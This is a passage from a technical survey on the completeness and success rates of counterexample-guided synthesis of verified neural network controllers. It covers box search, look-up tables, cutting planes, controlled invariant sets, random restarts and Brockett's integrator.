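### What the two answers prove

The method returns "unsatisfiable" if it has discarded every box. This proves that no parameters in the starting box meet the original condition. Correct parameters may still exist outside the starting box.

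The other answer, "δ-satisfiable", means only that some parameters satisfy f(θ, x) ≥ −δ at every state. Suppose the starting box contains only gains from −0.49 to 0, none of which is correct. The gain −0.49 moves x = 1 to 1.01, so f is −0.01 at x = 1. With δ = 0.001 the solver must return "unsatisfiable", but with δ = 0.05 it may return this gain, even though the state leaves the interval. A controller found this way therefore needs a further check by an ordinary verifier.

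Alternatively, the condition can include a margin larger than δ. A "δ-satisfiable" answer then proves the controller correct, but an "unsatisfiable" answer no longer rules out controllers with a smaller margin.

Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables and no control input, so it had to find only the three coefficients of a quadratic Lyapunov function. For a damped pendulum, they required a margin of 0.5 with δ = 0.05, and the search took 44 seconds. For the damped Mathieu system, whose dynamics contain sin(t), they required no margin, and the search took 27 seconds.

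The Mathieu formula covers only times t from 0.1 to 1. The returned function decreases at all these times, but at t = π/2 it increases at some states, such as x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.76, so it doesn't prove that the system is stable. Letting t range over a full period of the sine would have covered all times.

A neural network has far more than three parameters. Halving the range of each of 100 parameters just once gives 2^100, or about 10^30, boxes. A program that discarded a billion boxes per second would need about 40 trillion years to discard them all.

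Some of this work is duplicated, because reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change the controller. If the 100 weights belong to 20 neurons with five weights each, fixing the order of the neurons reduces the number of boxes to about 8 × 10^13. But one halving per weight is rarely enough, and each further halving multiplies the number of boxes. Cuts can remove large boxes early, as in the small example, but they aren't guaranteed to.

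### Look-up tables for piecewise-linear systems

A simpler kind of controller makes an exact search easier. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems*, divide the state space into cells and look for a table with one control input per cell. The specification is reach-avoid, and the method searches for the table and its proof together. The proof consists of

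- a set of safe states that contains the initial states and that no trajectory leaves;
- a whole number for each cell, called its rank, which is zero exactly in the goal, never rises along a trajectory and falls within a fixed number of steps.

An SMT solver can't easily represent the exact set of states that a cell moves to, so the method approximates this set from above and below, using a finer partition of the state space. The strengthened problem uses every part that the set touches, and if it has a solution, the table is correct. The weakened problem uses only the parts that lie entirely inside the set, and if it has no solution, no table with these cells has a proof of this form. If neither happens, the method refines the partition and tries again.

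Huang and colleagues prove that this process ends if the problem is robust, meaning that for some ε > 0, either one table and ranking work for all dynamics within ε of the model, or no dynamics within ε of the model allow a solution.

The safety part of the small example shows which problems this excludes. If the motor can deliver at most 0.6 in either direction, the state can move from x = 1 to 0.9, which leaves room for error. With a limit of 0.4, it moves to at least 1.1, so the task is clearly impossible. With a limit of exactly 0.5, it can move to 1, but any upward error in the model makes the task impossible. Only this last problem is not robust, and the method might keep refining its partition forever when given it.

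The theorem also needs an assumption that is missing from its proof. If the dynamics move a whole cell to a single point, no cell fits inside that point, however fine the partition is. For example, if x⁺ = u, with inputs between 2 and 3 and a safe set of [−1, 1], the task is impossible, and small errors in the model don't change that. But the weakened problem includes no movement at all, so it always has a solution and the method never stops.

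The experiments used a vehicle model with four state variables and a table of 768 cells. The solver CVC4 handled the roughly 7,000 constraints in 10 minutes. It found a working table for some arrangements of obstacles and proved that none exists for others, partly because the vehicle cannot turn on the spot. These proofs apply only to the given division into cells, and a finer one might work.

### Controllers with finitely many bits

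The counterexample loop always ends if the class of controllers is finite and the learner searches it exactly. Abate, Bessa and colleagues rely on this for linear plants in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, which extends their 2017 method. The controller multiplies each state variable by a gain stored in 16 bits, so with three state variables and one input there are 2^48 (about 3 × 10^14) possible controllers. A model checker turns the search into a Boolean formula, so it doesn't have to try them one by one.

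The learner looks for gains that make the system stable and keep it safe when it starts from one initial state. The verifier then tests every corner of the box of initial states. In exact arithmetic, testing the corners is enough for a linear system, because every other trajectory from the box is a weighted average of the trajectories from the corners.

With fixed-point arithmetic, the method solved 17 of 19 problems and timed out after five hours on the other two. With floating-point arithmetic it solved all 19, including those two in about 190 and 21 seconds. Abate and colleagues selected problems that they could solve in at least one of the two formats, so these figures are not a success rate. They attribute failures on other problems to timeouts, to limits on the precision of the plant model, and to cases where no controller may exist for the given sampling time and number of bits. When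 the loop stops early, the guarantee that it would eventually end doesn't help to identify which of these causes applies.

The safety proof also has a gap. It claims that checking a certain number of steps is enough to guarantee safety forever, and that this number is zero if the closed loop has only real eigenvalues. A counterexample is

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 3x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.8x₂.

This system is stable, with real eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. The benchmarks allow initial values up to 0.5 and require every variable to stay between −1.5 and 1.5. From x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, x₁ moves to 1.95 in one step. The method detects this violation only if it checks more steps than the theorem requires.

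A class can also consist of a few networks that have already been trained. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) gives a drone one network for each region it may have to visit, then searches for an order of networks that completes a task such as "visit region 1, then region 2". The class is small, but the search is still incomplete. It over-approximates the reachable states, and it keeps the first network that works for each leg, even if another would make the next leg easier.

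Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros state three conditions under which the method is complete: the drone can't use a network to reposition itself before a leg, only one network is available for each leg, and the reachable sets are accurate. They also say that computing exact reachable sets is intractable, so the last condition rarely holds.

### Cutting planes for convex families

Infinite classes are easier to search when the correct parameters form a convex set, meaning that every point between two solutions is also a solution. For linear controllers in the small example, the correct gains are those from −2.5 to −0.5. Suppose the learner starts with the range from −8 to 8 and always proposes the midpoint.

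| Candidate k | Where x = 1 moves | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | [−8, −0.5] |
| −4.25 | −2.75 | [−2.5, −0.5] |
| −1.5 | 0 | The candidate is correct |

Even a less helpful counterexample would remove the midpoint and everything on one side of it. The range therefore at least halves in each round, and the loop can't creep towards a limit as it can when the learner makes only the smallest correction.

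With several parameters, each counterexample defines a plane and removes everything on one side. This is a cutting-plane method. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply it to a ReLU controller that someone has already trained. They look for a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. At any fixed state x, the condition

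g(x)ᵀPg(x) − xᵀPx < 0

is linear in the entries of P, even though the closed loop g contains a neural network. The suitable matrices P therefore form a convex set. A mixed-integer solver looks for counterexamples, and the learner proposes a point near the centre of the remaining set. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop finds a Lyapunov function in finitely many rounds if the suitable matrices fill a region with positive volume.

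Convexity greatly lowers the bound on the number of rounds. One standard version proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, so each cut removes at least 1/n of the volume, where n is the number of parameters. A quadratic Lyapunov function for six state variables has 21 coefficients, so n = 21. If the search starts in a ball 1,000 times as wide as some ball of solutions, it needs at most about 3,000 rounds. The margin argument for general classes gives a bound of about 10^69 for the same sizes.

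Searching for the controller as well usually makes the problem non-convex. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) looks for a control Lyapunov function, a function V such that at every state some allowed input decreases V. A formula can then compute a suitable input from V. Different choices of V may need different inputs at the same state, so the set of control Lyapunov functions need not be convex.

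They ask a demonstrator for an input at each counterexample and require V to decrease under that input, which makes the condition linear in the coefficients of V. The demonstrator can be a slow planning program with no guarantee of its own, because the verifier checks the final V. But if the search runs out of functions, this shows only that no function in the family agrees with all the demonstrations. A different input at one of those states might have allowed a solution.

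The family may also be too small. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan note that if some controller makes the state converge exponentially fast, a polynomial control Lyapunov function exists, but nobody has a bound on its degree. Raising the degree after each failure might eventually produce such a function, but could never prove that none exists.

The correct weights of a neural controller don't form a convex set. In the small network, the midpoint between two correct settings gave the controller u = 0, which is incorrect. A plane that removes an incorrect setting may therefore remove correct ones too. Fixing the hidden layers and training only the last layer avoids this problem in simple cases. With a1 = 1 and a2 = −1, the next state is linear in w1 and w2 at every x, and the correct pairs form a convex set. The guarantee then covers only controllers that use these hidden neurons.

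### States beyond any controller

Each of these impossibility proofs applies to only one class of controllers or certificates. A stronger kind of proof considers the control inputs directly. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. The largest such set of safe states contains exactly the states from which the system can be kept safe.

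In the small example, suppose the motor can deliver at most 0.4 in either direction. From x = 0.9, even its full effort toward zero lets the state move to 0.95 and then to 1.025, outside the interval. From x = 0.8, it can keep the state at 0.8 forever. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore [−0.8, 0.8], and no controller of any kind could keep the system safe from x = 0.9.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this set with boxes from inside and outside. The outer computation first marks states from which every input leads out of the safe region. It then repeatedly marks states from which every input leads out of the safe region or into a marked box. In the example, with very small boxes, it marks states above 0.933, then above 0.889, then above 0.859, and the threshold approaches 0.8.

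The inner computation starts with the whole safe region and repeatedly discards boxes for which it finds no single input that sends the entire box into the remaining set. When it has no more boxes to discard, every remaining box has an input that keeps the system safe, and these inputs together form a controller.

The program needs to test only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs for a box. The computed bounds on the next state shift linearly as the input changes. Whether they fit inside the remaining set can change only when one of their edges crosses the edge of a box, so the program tests one input between each pair of neighbouring crossings.

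Some states near the boundary remain undetermined. With boxes of width 0.01 in the small example, the outer computation stops less than 0.03 from the true boundary. Ye and colleagues prove that both computations end with correct results. They do not prove that the undetermined region shrinks to nothing as the boxes get smaller, although it did shrink in their examples.

Both examples had two state variables. For a car keeping its lane with steering limited to 5 degrees, the inner computation took 3.81 seconds at a resolution of 1,024 boxes per axis. For an object moving through a turbulent flow, it took 80 seconds at the same resolution and about 34 minutes at 4,096 boxes per axis. A neural network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons modeled the flow, so the verdicts apply to this learned model, not the flow itself.

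The computation required depends mainly on the number of state variables, not on the size of any controller. With six state variables, 1,024 boxes per axis would give up to about 10^18 boxes.

### Random restarts

The cheapest way to improve an incomplete method is to run it again with new random numbers. If every run succeeds with probability at least p > 0, independently of the others, the chance that k runs all fail is at most

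(1 − p)^k.

This tends to 0 as k grows. A procedure whose chance of success tends to 1 is called probabilistically complete. It needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of success. The table assumes that each run takes 10 minutes.

| Success probability p | Runs for a 95% chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
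| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 57 years |

For the small network, at least 47% of runs fail, so the probability p that a run succeeds is at most 53%. If p is close to 53%, five runs all fail about 2% of the time. About 0.3% of random starting weights are correct without any training, so p is positive as long as the loop verifies the starting weights before changing them.

The same argument works for larger networks. If the class contains a controller that is correct with some margin at every state, small changes to its weights leave it correct, so all weights in a small ball around them are correct too. Normally distributed starting weights land in this ball with positive probability. The verifier must also be able to accept controllers in the ball within its time limit.

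In other cases p is zero, so restarting never helps. This happens if the verifier rejects every controller in the class, as interval arithmetic without splitting does for the small network, or if the learner always starts from weights where training gets stuck.

The fact that p is positive gives almost no information about its size. For example, with 100 weights, a margin of 0.1 and a condition whose value changes by at most 3 per unit distance in weight space, the guaranteed ball has a radius of about 0.03. Standard normal starting weights land in it with a probability below 10^−227. Training usually makes success far more likely because it can reach correct weights from far away, but no theorem gives the size of this increase for a given problem.

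The runs must also be independent. Reusing the weights of a failed run can lead to the same dead end. Reusing its counterexamples may help, but p must then hold for every run, conditional on all earlier failures.

### Guarantees for networks of useful size

The methods differ in what they can rule out and in what makes them expensive.

| Method | What it can rule out | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
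| Box search | All parameters in the starting box | Number of parameters |
| Look-up tables | Tables with a proof of the chosen form | Number of cells |
| Finite-precision gains | All gains with the given number of bits | Total number of bits |
| Cutting planes | Certificates in a convex family | Verifying each candidate |
| Controlled invariant sets | Every controller, for some initial states | Number of state variables |
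| Random restarts | Nothing | The unknown p |

None of these methods offers a practical guarantee of finding the weights of a network with hundreds of parameters. Random restarts apply to networks of any size, but usually with no useful value for p. Cutting planes can find a certificate for a trained network if the verifier can handle that network.

For systems with few state variables, computing controlled invariant sets is the most useful of these methods because it can show, before training, whether a safe controller exists. If an initial state lies outside the outer approximation, no network can meet the specification. If all initial states lie inside the inner approximation, a safe controller exists, and the computation produces one that chooses an input for each box.

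Even then, a neural network may not be able to replace the table. Avoiding an obstacle may require a sharp left turn from one state and a sharp right turn from a neighboring state. A table can switch between the two, but an ordinary neural network's output changes continuously with the state, so it has to pass through the steering commands in between, which lead into the obstacle.

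## How often the loop succeeds in published experiments

No theorem gives a useful success probability for neural synthesis loops, so estimates have to come from experiments. Researchers run the same program several times with different random seeds and count the successful runs. Most of the studies below used four to ten runs per problem. With so few runs, a reported success rate of 100% rules out a very poor method but not a moderately unreliable one. A method that succeeds on 55% of runs would still succeed in five out of five about one time in 20, and a method that succeeds on 74% of runs would succeed in ten out of ten about as often.

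### The two-stage Zubov method

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* gives success rates for systems with two to twelve state variables. The method trains a controller and a Lyapunov function V together to make the region of attraction as large as possible.

It uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes this region exactly. In one version, the function is

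W(x) = tanh(a · ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖^p dt),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after a start at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the state's distance from the equilibrium over its whole future. If the state never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Inside the region of attraction W is below 1, and it rises to 1 at the border.

For example, in the closed loop dx/dt = −x + x³, states between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and states outside this interval move away. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at the equilibrium and reaches 1 at x = ±1. The simpler function x² also decreases along every trajectory inside the interval, but its values do not indicate where the region ends.

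The first stage trains V to behave like W, drawing one batch of samples from states where V is currently below a threshold close to 1 and another from states where V is almost 1. Uniform sampling would rarely select states from the first group. For the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The program also simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to contain those that converge. The cartpole's box grew from 0.4 in every direction to between 3.6 and 13.2.

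The second stage is a counterexample-guided loop. A gradient search looks for states where V fails to decrease, and the learner trains on the worst of them while extra loss terms keep V close to its earlier shape.

α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that V decreases wherever it lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory leaves the box from inside the region. If it finds a counterexample to the decrease, it moves the nearer threshold past that state and continues, without rechecking the boxes it has already proved. A violation therefore shrinks the proved region instead of causing the run to fail, unless the thresholds meet. On the cartpole, the thresholds ended at 0.0068 and 0.95, and the excluded set around the equilibrium was 0.003% of the region.

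The table compares the two-stage method's success rates over five runs with those of two earlier methods, one from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* and the other from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*. The last column gives the strictest check that the two-stage method passed.

| System | State variables | Lyapunov-stable Neural Control | Certified Training | Two-stage | Check passed |
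|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 100% | 80% | 100% | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 60% | 40% | 100% | Proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 100% | 60% | 100% | Proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | – | 20% | 100% | Proof |
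| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | – | 80% | 100% | Attack search |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 100% | 80% | 100% | Attack search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | – | 100% | Attack search |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | – | 100% | Trajectories |

A difference between three and five successes on one system could easily be due to chance. The totals over the six two-variable problems are stronger evidence. The two-stage method succeeded in 30 of 30 runs, while the other two succeeded in 25 and 21. The comparison is still approximate because the earlier methods work in discrete time.

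The rates also don't reflect the size of the region, so a method that may choose its own region can succeed by proving its result for only a very small one. On the cartpole, an older method called DITL succeeded in every run too, but its regions had an average volume of 0.021, compared with 306 for the two-stage method.

### Trajectories, attacks and proofs

The paper repeated the experiments on the cartpole and the 2D quadrotor with parts of the method removed, and applied three checks to the results. The weakest simulates trajectories from random states in the region and tests whether they converge. The second, an attack search, uses gradients to look for states where the certificate's conditions fail. The strictest is a formal proof.

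| Training | Trajectories | Attack search | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, but with random samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexample loop only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% on the cartpole |

The rates were the same for both systems, except that the full method has no proof rate for the quadrotor. If each entry comes from five runs, as in the main experiments, a change from 0% to 100% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

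When used alone, the counterexample loop fails because it starts too far from a solution. According to the paper, without a good starting point the loop can't easily remove the counterexamples it finds, so they accumulate. After the first stage, the loop only has to correct a controller that already works.

The results in the second row can come from good controllers with a slightly faulty V. Simulated trajectories test whether the controller brings the system to the equilibrium, while the attack search tests whether V decreases everywhere in the region. A good controller with a faulty V therefore passes the first test and fails the second. The 3D quadrotor seems to be such a case. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, yet longer attack searches often found states where V failed to decrease, even after a long second stage.

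Proofs were the bottleneck as the number of state variables grew. α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds for each two-variable system, but 21 hours for the cartpole, compared with about 2 hours for training. For the 2D quadrotor, it took 58 hours to prove that trajectories cannot leave the set where V ≤ 0.2, which doesn't show that they converge. The older solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and returned no result for the cartpole.

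### Conditions that hold by construction

A certificate can be easier to verify if its design guarantees some of the conditions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, from November 2026, tested this on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two state variables. The controllers had 177 parameters, and the neural Lyapunov functions had 321 to 342. The mixed-integer solver CPLEX had 15 minutes per run to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in a fixed training region except a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

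The study compared six kinds of Lyapunov function over five seeds, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded. The one that failed was a pendulum run with an input-convex network, whose output is always a convex function of the state.

With nearly every run successful, the number of verification rounds says more about the designs.

| Lyapunov function | Rounds, pendulum | Rounds, path tracking |
|---|---|---|
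| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary network, made positive by construction | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| PLNet | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Quadratic function | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A PLNet is a network whose output always lies between two multiples of ‖x‖². This makes it positive away from the equilibrium and limits how steeply it can grow. The ordinary network made positive by construction needed more rounds than the unmodified one, so removing the positivity condition did not by itself shorten the search. The bounds on a PLNet's shape more plausibly explain its advantage.

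The quadratic function, the simplest of the six, never needed a second round. Success on these two systems therefore doesn't require a neural certificate, though one can prove a larger region. For the pendulum, the proven region had an average area of 132 with a PLNet and 60 with the quadratic function. On path tracking, the two areas were close at first, but after a procedure that extended the proof beyond the training region, the quadratic function's area was more than twice the PLNet's.

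Built-in conditions made a much larger difference on a harder problem in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). The problem has four state variables and requires a spacecraft to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller had two layers of 20 ReLUs, the certificate had two layers of 30, and the verifier was Marabou. Each setting had five runs of up to 12 hours.

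A standard reach-avoid certificate succeeded in one of 25 runs, on the smallest of five starting regions. Mandal and colleagues fixed the certificate's value in advance on the goal and unsafe sets, so the network only had to learn its values on the states in between. With starting positions up to 2 metres from the target along each axis, all five runs succeeded. Two of five succeeded at 3 metres, and none succeeded at 4 or 5 metres.

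Dividing the task into stages extended the proof to larger regions. The first controller docks from nearby, and each later one only has to bring the spacecraft into the region where the previous certificate guarantees success. With five stages, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. Every run of the second and later stages succeeded.

### Fossil over ten seeds

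The framework of Edwards and colleagues, which underlies the tool Fossil 2.0, has the broadest set of repeated runs, with ten on each of 26 benchmarks. The verifier is Z3 or dReal. The certificates are small, typically with one or two layers of 4 to 16 neurons. Almost all the controllers are linear, so the success rates mostly measure how often the search finds a neural certificate alongside a simple controller.

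The success rate was 100% on most benchmarks. The lowest rate, 50%, was for a system with two state variables and no controller to learn. Its starting set consists of separate pieces, and the certificate has to cover all of them without extending to nearby unstable states. A safety benchmark with eight state variables, also without a controller, reached 70%, so the number of state variables alone is a poor predictor of success.

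One change to the training loss had a clear effect. Early in training the certificate is still poor and gives the controller little guidance, so Edwards and colleagues added a term that directly rewards motion towards the origin:

(1/N) · Σ ⟨x, f(x)⟩ / (‖x‖ · ‖f(x)‖).

Each term of the sum is −1 if the closed loop moves the state x straight towards the origin and +1 if it moves it straight away. With the sum, 58 of 60 runs succeeded on the six reach-avoid benchmarks with a controller, including variants that require the system to stay near the goal. Without it, 48 of 60 succeeded. Both failures with the sum came from the same benchmark, which has three state variables and one input.

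Better software can raise the success rate. On two barrier benchmarks, Fossil 1.0 succeeded in 40% and 50% of runs, while Fossil 2.0 succeeded in every run with the same network sizes and activations, so the earlier failures were not caused by networks that were too small. Edwards and colleagues credit the improvement to a tuned loss, better communication between learner and verifier, and a better implementation.

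### What stops a run

These experiments most strongly support the importance of a good starting point. The two-stage method failed without its first stage, and the structured-function study starts from controllers that imitate LQR. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also starts both networks from LQR solutions. It limits in advance how steep the networks can be, which gives its branch-and-bound verifier tighter bounds, and it requires V to decrease under every disturbance up to a known size. All four runs succeeded on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. With only four runs, a true success rate of 50% would still produce this result about 6% of the time.

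Even from a good starting point, the loop can fail if the verifier runs out of resources. Preciado trained certificates for a system with three state variables. The verifier certified 11 of 20 runs and was inconclusive on the other nine. In an exploratory test, the verifier certified additional candidates with unchanged weights when given a larger budget, so at least some of the candidates it had failed to certify were already correct.

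Having more state variables matters mainly because it makes proofs harder. In the two-stage experiments, training produced controllers that passed the trajectory test even with twelve variables, but the full stability proofs covered systems with at most four. The proofs by Kong and colleagues covered systems with at most five.

On problems with few variables, the certificate's design can be the main obstacle instead. The clearest evidence comes from the spacecraft experiments, where the number of successes changed even though the system, network sizes and time limit stayed the same.

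### Why the rates are hard to compare

The studies measure different things under the name of success.

| Study | Runs per setting | Limit | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | 5 | Maximum number of training iterations | Stability on a region that the verifier may shrink |
| Structured functions | 5 | 15 minutes | The conditions on a fixed training region |
| Edwards and colleagues | 10 | 25 or 100 rounds | The chosen specification |
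| Mandal and colleagues | 5 | 12 hours | Reach-avoid from a fixed starting region |

The limit on rounds can by itself change the success rate considerably. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin trained networks to rate how suitable a household robot's actions are. This task involves no dynamics but uses the same kind of loop. They ran one experiment for each of 30 combinations of property, network and learning rate, and all 30 produced a verified network after 2 to 136 rounds. Nine needed more than 25 rounds, so the 25-round limit that Edwards and colleagues generally use would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 70%.

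Their results also depended heavily on tuning. For one network and property, the loop needed 9 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, 11 at 0.001 and 136 at 0.0001. The last run took more than 14 hours, and the network's error on test data more than doubled. They ran each combination only once, so the effect of the learning rate cannot be separated from chance.

Most papers tune their settings before they count successes. The two-stage method still needs carefully chosen loss weights and simulation steps, although its paper describes it as easier to tune than earlier methods. Mandal and colleagues chose the smallest networks that let their loop finish in a reasonable time. The reported success rates therefore apply to settings that had already worked, so the first attempt on a new system will probably do worse.

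Averages can also hide failures. If a study measures the running time of only successful runs, a method that fails on all its hard runs can look fast. The structured-function study counts the region of a failed run as zero, which rightly lowers the average, but it averages rounds and running times only over successful runs. Edwards and colleagues also time only successful runs.

The five-stage spacecraft proof took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. With average times, it would take about 11 hours. The first stage was the 3-metre problem, on which three of five runs had failed after 12 hours each, so someone who tried each stage only once would complete the chain about 40% of the time. Running five copies in parallel and keeping the first success makes the shorter time realistic, but takes about five times as much computation.

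Published successes can also be wrong. The two-stage paper points out that the released code of Chang and colleagues forces the steering input for their path-following vehicle to be zero at the target state. A vehicle on a circular path must keep steering, so the target is not an equilibrium and the stability guarantee fails. In another method's released controllers for the double integrator, the input at the target was 0.37 when it should have been 0. Checking the controller's output at the target would have revealed both errors.

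The selection of problems is harder to correct for. When a paper leaves out the systems on which every run failed, its success rate covers only systems on which at least one run succeeded.

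## What reaching the iteration limit shows

When a run reaches its iteration limit, the verifier has accepted none of the candidates that the learner submitted. The run establishes nothing beyond that, but it is easy to read more into it:

1. The procedure returned no controller within N rounds.
2. Therefore the class contains no correct controller.

This argument is invalid without the premise that the procedure returns a correct controller within N rounds whenever the class contains one. That premise is completeness within the limit, which gradient-based loops generally don't guarantee for any N. Soundness doesn't imply the premise, because it concerns only the controllers that a run returns.

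The qualifier "within N rounds" is needed even for a complete procedure. The earlier search over eleven linear gains from 0 to −1 has an ideal learner and a complete verifier. If it stops after two rounds, it has ruled out only the gains that fail at its two counterexamples.

Even the valid version of the argument applies only to the class of controllers searched. If the list of gains ended at −0.4, an exhaustive search would correctly show that no gain on the list works, even though a gain of −0.6 does.

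### The status of the last candidate

The last candidate is unverified but not necessarily unsafe. If the verdict was "refuted" and a direct check confirms the counterexample, the candidate breaks a required condition. But if the candidate includes a certificate, only the certificate may be at fault, and the controller may still be safe.

A candidate with the verdict "unknown" may be correct or incorrect. The controller u = −0.5x in the small example is correct, yet branch-and-bound with interval arithmetic never accepts it. The experiments of Wang and colleagues include two incorrect controllers that their verifier could not prove safe, the DDPG controllers for cruise control and the oscillator. Simulation was enough to show that both violate the reach-avoid specification. One of the 500 cruise runs entered the unsafe set, and the oscillator controller reached its goal in only 79.2% of runs.

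Simulating the last candidate controller is a next step that takes little compute. A single trajectory that violates the specification proves the controller incorrect, but simulation can't prove it correct, even if a thousand trajectories show no violation.

### Five causes in the small example

The small example can fail in at least five ways that have the same visible outcome. In each row of the table, the run ends without a verified controller.

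| Cause | Setup | Does a correct controller exist? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible specification | The motor delivers at most 0.4 in either direction | No | A smaller interval or a stronger motor |
| Class too small | The network has one ReLU and no biases | Yes, outside the class | A second ReLU |
| Stuck training | Both ReLUs output 0 for every negative x | Yes, in the class | New starting weights |
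| Weak verifier | Interval arithmetic on a single box | Yes, in the class | More boxes |
| Limit too low | The run needs three rounds but may use only two | Yes, in the class | More rounds |

With the weak motor, the state x = 1 moves to at least 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so no controller works on [−1, 1]. A controller does exist for [−0.8, 0.8], but at the endpoints the motor must deliver exactly its maximum, which leaves no room for error. On [−0.7, 0.7], every linear gain between about −0.57 and −0.5 works.

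How a network is kept within the motor's limits can determine whether a correct one exists. *Neural-NPV Control* passes the network's output through a tanh and scales the result to the allowed range. For this motor the controller would be u = 0.4·tanh(z), where z is the network's output. A tanh never reaches 1, so |u| stays below 0.4. No network of this form is correct on [−0.8, 0.8], although a controller that clips its output at 0.4 can be. On [−0.7, 0.7] the tanh doesn't rule out a correct network, since an input of 0.35 is enough at the ends.

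The class with one ReLU contains only controllers of the form u = w·ReLU(ax), whose output has the same sign at every state where it isn't zero. A correct controller for the example must output at least 0.5 at x = −1 and at most −0.5 at x = 1, so the class contains none. This is still true if the controllers can have a bias inside the ReLU. If they can also have a bias at the output, the class does contain a correct controller, because −1.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 1.5 equals −1.5x on the whole interval.

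### Brockett's integrator

A class can also be too small when it contains neural networks of every size. The standard example is a system with three state variables and two inputs, known as Brockett's integrator or the nonholonomic integrator:

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

The inputs move x₁ and x₂ directly. To change x₃, the state has to move in the plane of x₁ and x₂, and one trip around a circle of radius 1 changes x₃ by 2π. Suitable inputs can therefore bring the system from any state to any other, but no continuous controller that depends only on the current state makes the origin stable.

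This follows from a condition that Roger Brockett published in 1983. If a continuous controller stabilises dx/dt = f(x, u) at a point, then for every sufficiently small vector v, some state x and input u must satisfy f(x, u) = v. Kvalheim (2023), in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, gives a short proof of a generalisation, which runs as follows in this case:

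1. A stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function V. On the surface of a small level set of V, the closed loop's velocity points inwards everywhere.
2. Subtracting a small enough constant vector v leaves every velocity on the surface pointing inwards.
3. A continuous field of velocities that points inwards all over such a surface must be zero somewhere inside. At that state, the original velocity equals v.

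For the integrator, no state and input produce v = (0, 0, ε) with ε ≠ 0, because the first two components require u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes the third 0 as well. Therefore, no such controller exists. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) states the result for continuous controllers whose closed loop has exactly one trajectory from each state. The result covers ordinary ReLU and tanh networks because they are continuous and their slopes are bounded.

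A counterexample-guided loop would therefore reach its iteration limit on this system whatever its network size, random seed or number of rounds. Excluding a small ball around the equilibrium from the check doesn't help either, as long as a ball-shaped level set of V encloses it, because the proof uses only the velocities on the surface of that set.

A controller exists outside the class. Hespanha and Morse (1998), in *Stabilization of Nonholonomic Integrators via Logic-Based Switching*, designed one that switches between modes. Near the x₃ axis, constant inputs push the state away from the axis. In the next mode, x₃ shrinks while the distance from the axis grows, and in the one after that, both shrink. The regions for these modes overlap, and the controller keeps its current mode until the state leaves that mode's region. Its input at a given state can therefore depend on what happened before,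 which a function of the current state can't reproduce. Hespanha and Morse proved that the state converges to the origin exponentially fast.

The example matters in practice because, as they note, a local change of coordinates can turn any system of this type with three state variables and two inputs into the integrator. One such system is the usual model of a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but not slide sideways. An engineer who trains a network to park this robot at an exact position and heading should give the network a memory or a clock as an additional input, rather than more neurons.

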